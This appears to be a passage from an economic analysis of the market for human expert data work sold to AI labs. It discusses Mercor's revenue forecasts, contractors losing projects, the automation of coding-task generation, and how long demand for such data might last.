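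Revenue is a less reliable guide to the demand for people. A vendor that sells the same dataset to three labs earns more without hiring more people. Mercor forecasts that it will keep a larger share of each invoice. If it does, its revenue will have to grow by 52% by 2030 to keep its direct costs, mainly experts' pay, at the same level. It expected growth to slow from 163% in the first half of 2026 to 40% in the second, although it may have given investors a cautious forecast.

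Contractors' accounts of vanishing work fit both the labs' view and the opposing one. The screenwriter Ruth Fowler lost her seven projects in early 2026, while the marketplaces' revenue was rising fast. A lab that has bought enough screenwriting tasks may move on to nursing, so total demand can grow even if each group of experts is needed only briefly. Falling demand would mean fewer paid hours across all vendors, but vendors do not regularly publish their hours. Mercor's total of 2.5 million hours in the second quarter of 2026 cannot show a trend without comparable totals for earlier and later quarters.

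The progress of automation is the best evidence on the labs' side. DeepSeek's latest pipeline for coding tasks does work that, a year or two earlier, would have required many engineers. In January, however, coding environments were still the most in demand, even though coding was the easiest field to automate. Labs seem to have used software to produce the simpler tasks and paid people to produce harder ones. This can continue only while people can find useful tasks that models cannot produce.

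If Kang is right, labs will need experts in hundreds of fields, which favours marketplaces. If skills carry over well between fields, labs will need fewer but harder tasks. That would suit small expert teams at first, though these are also the teams a lab can most easily hire or replace.

Even a vendor's estimate implies that the boom could be fairly short. Mercor told 虎嗅网 that the frontier labs have so far produced only 2–5% of the data they need. Mercor has an incentive to make the remaining market look large, and it is unclear how anyone could measure this share. But if the total need stayed fixed and the amount of data collected doubled every year, the labs would have all the data they need in four to six years. Demand could last longer than that only if the work people want models to do kept changing, or if models continued to need people to show them how to do it.
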